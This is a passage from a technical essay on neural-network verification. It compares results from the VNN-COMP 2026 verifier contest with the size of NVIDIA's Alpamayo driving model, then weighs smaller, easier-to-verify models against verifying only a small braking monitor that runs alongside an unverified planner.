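Part of the gap exists even when a network is verified on its own, outside the control loop. The annual contest for network verifiers gives each tool a network, a range of inputs and a requirement on the output, and the tool must prove the requirement or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. Each tool usually had six hours in total for all the queries in a benchmark. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier used for most of the braking results, and the next table shows its results.

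| Network | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | All 18 proved |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 proved, 12 refuted, 1 open |
| Classifier for a moving indoor camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 open |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 proved, 77 open |
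| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour | All 6 refuted |

The photo classifier, the largest network in the contest, has 75 times as many parameters as the largest controller verified in a loop, and Alpamayo has 80 times as many as the classifier. The 6,000-fold gap therefore splits into two roughly equal factors, one between loops and single networks and one between single networks and Alpamayo. For image values, the corresponding factors are 16 and 40, which make up a 650-fold gap.

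This comparison overstates what the verifiers can do, because the queries on large networks cover very small sets of images. Queries on the photo classifier start from one photograph and range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. For the indoor camera, one example in the benchmark is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. The smallest pieces in the 2026 braking proof were 10 centimetres long, about 5,000 times that range. The braking proof could handle pieces that large partly because its surrogate links every pixel to the car's position, while the indoor benchmark gives each pixel its own independent range.

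Transformers are hard to verify even when they are tiny. The two in the contest have two and three layers, compared with 36 in Alpamayo's language model, and classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Both also use a substitute for layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, because verifiers can compute only loose bounds on its output. Layer normalization divides by a number that depends on the input, so uncertainty about the image makes the divisor uncertain too.

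The 77 open queries may be easier than they look, since another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But there is reason to doubt those proofs, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. False proofs would also be hard to notice on this benchmark, because its designers removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples.

The image generators are the fairest comparison with a loop because they resemble those in the 2024 braking system, and the verifier has to carry bounds on a few inputs through a whole generated image. α,β-CROWN decided all but one of these 21 queries, although the largest network has 12 times as many parameters as the 2024 transformer car's generator and perception network combined. Network size alone therefore doesn't explain why the verified loops are so small.

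Verifying a control loop takes many more queries than an isolated check. Following 10,000 cells for 238 steps takes 2.4 million queries, or up to 680,000 hours at 17 minutes each. In a loop, a loose answer to one query also makes the next one harder, whereas an isolated query can leave a small range of distances undecided without affecting anything else.

Neither annual contest measures progress on control loops with cameras. VNN-COMP covers neural networks on their own, outside any control loop, and Akinwande and colleagues point out in *Closing the Loop* that the closed-loop competition includes no systems with cameras.

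### The case for smaller surrogates and better algorithms

In their work on stochastic world models, Akinwande and colleagues argue that a well-designed surrogate can be both realistic and easy to verify. They built theirs from operations that verifiers bound well, which is why they left out layer normalization. Their next goals include training on images from real cameras and finding tighter bounds for attention, which would let them verify the 2024 perception network.

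Geng and colleagues, who dropped latent variables, argue that researchers set the ranges of these variables too wide, so the verifier has to cover images the system would never produce. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 braking proof, whose ranges were very narrow.

Recent progress supports the optimists, but I wouldn't extrapolate from it because the trend rests on two systems. The taxiing aircraft's perception network had about 2,300 parameters in 2021, while the one in the 2024 transformer car had 1.73 million, about 750 times as many. Another four years at that pace would reach Alpamayo's size. However, the 2026 colour proof used a smaller perception network, with 98,000 parameters, because attention took too much computation.

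Verifiers are also becoming easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, decided 3,108 queries, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Stanley Bak, who worked on the 2024 braking proof, and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A different kind of proof could avoid some of the repetition of checking step after step. One contest benchmark adds a certificate, a small network that marks out a set of safe states. If the verifier proves that the system can't leave this set in a single step, then a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 queries of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. None of the systems had a camera, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

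Carmakers could choose models that are easier to verify. In NVIDIA's tests, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the error in the planned path by only 11%, so a smaller model wouldn't necessarily drive much worse. Using fewer tokens would also help, because attention scores every pair of tokens. Sixteen images at 160 tokens each give 6.6 million pairs. NVIDIA also tried compressing each image to 8 tokens, which would leave about 16,000 pairs, fewer than in the 2024 colour generator. Compression lowered path errors by 2%. However, the compression step has its own attention layers, which a proof would have to include.

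Even the half-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is about 270 times the size of the largest controller verified in a closed loop. A more basic difficulty is that the model doesn't always drive safely, and no verifier can prove a false claim that it does. In 75 simulated scenarios that NVIDIA chose for their difficulty, it left the drivable area 11% of the time. A perfect verifier would return counterexamples for those failures, which would be useful to engineers but wouldn't make the system verified.

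### The case for verifying only parts

Researchers act on this view more often than they argue for it. Hsieh and colleagues left the vision network out of their proof and assumed a limit on its errors, and Huang and colleagues propagated sets only through the part of a robot's policy after the image encoder. The team behind NNV, a verifier in the contest, added a statistical method for networks too large for its exact and worst-case methods, and accepts that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. Marco Casadio and three colleagues, who designed a contest benchmark of small text classifiers, suggest using verified networks to filter the input to larger language systems.

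For a car, the equivalent would be a small verified braking system running alongside a large unverified planner. At each step, the car checks whether the planner's next command could take it to a state from which the small system isn't proven able to stop in time. If so, the small system takes over and brakes. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it holds whether the planner has 11 billion parameters or a trillion.

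I think this is the more realistic route for anything like Alpamayo, because the work it takes doesn't grow with the size of the planner. It needs a reliable way to tell whether the car is still in V. The colour car's perception network has an average distance error of 0.38 metres, so the system would have to intervene early and would sometimes brake unnecessarily. So far, V would contain 4,677 of the colour benchmark's 10,000 cells, all with a parked car straight ahead. In fast traffic, braking can itself cause a crash, and proving that it doesn't would require a model of the car behind.
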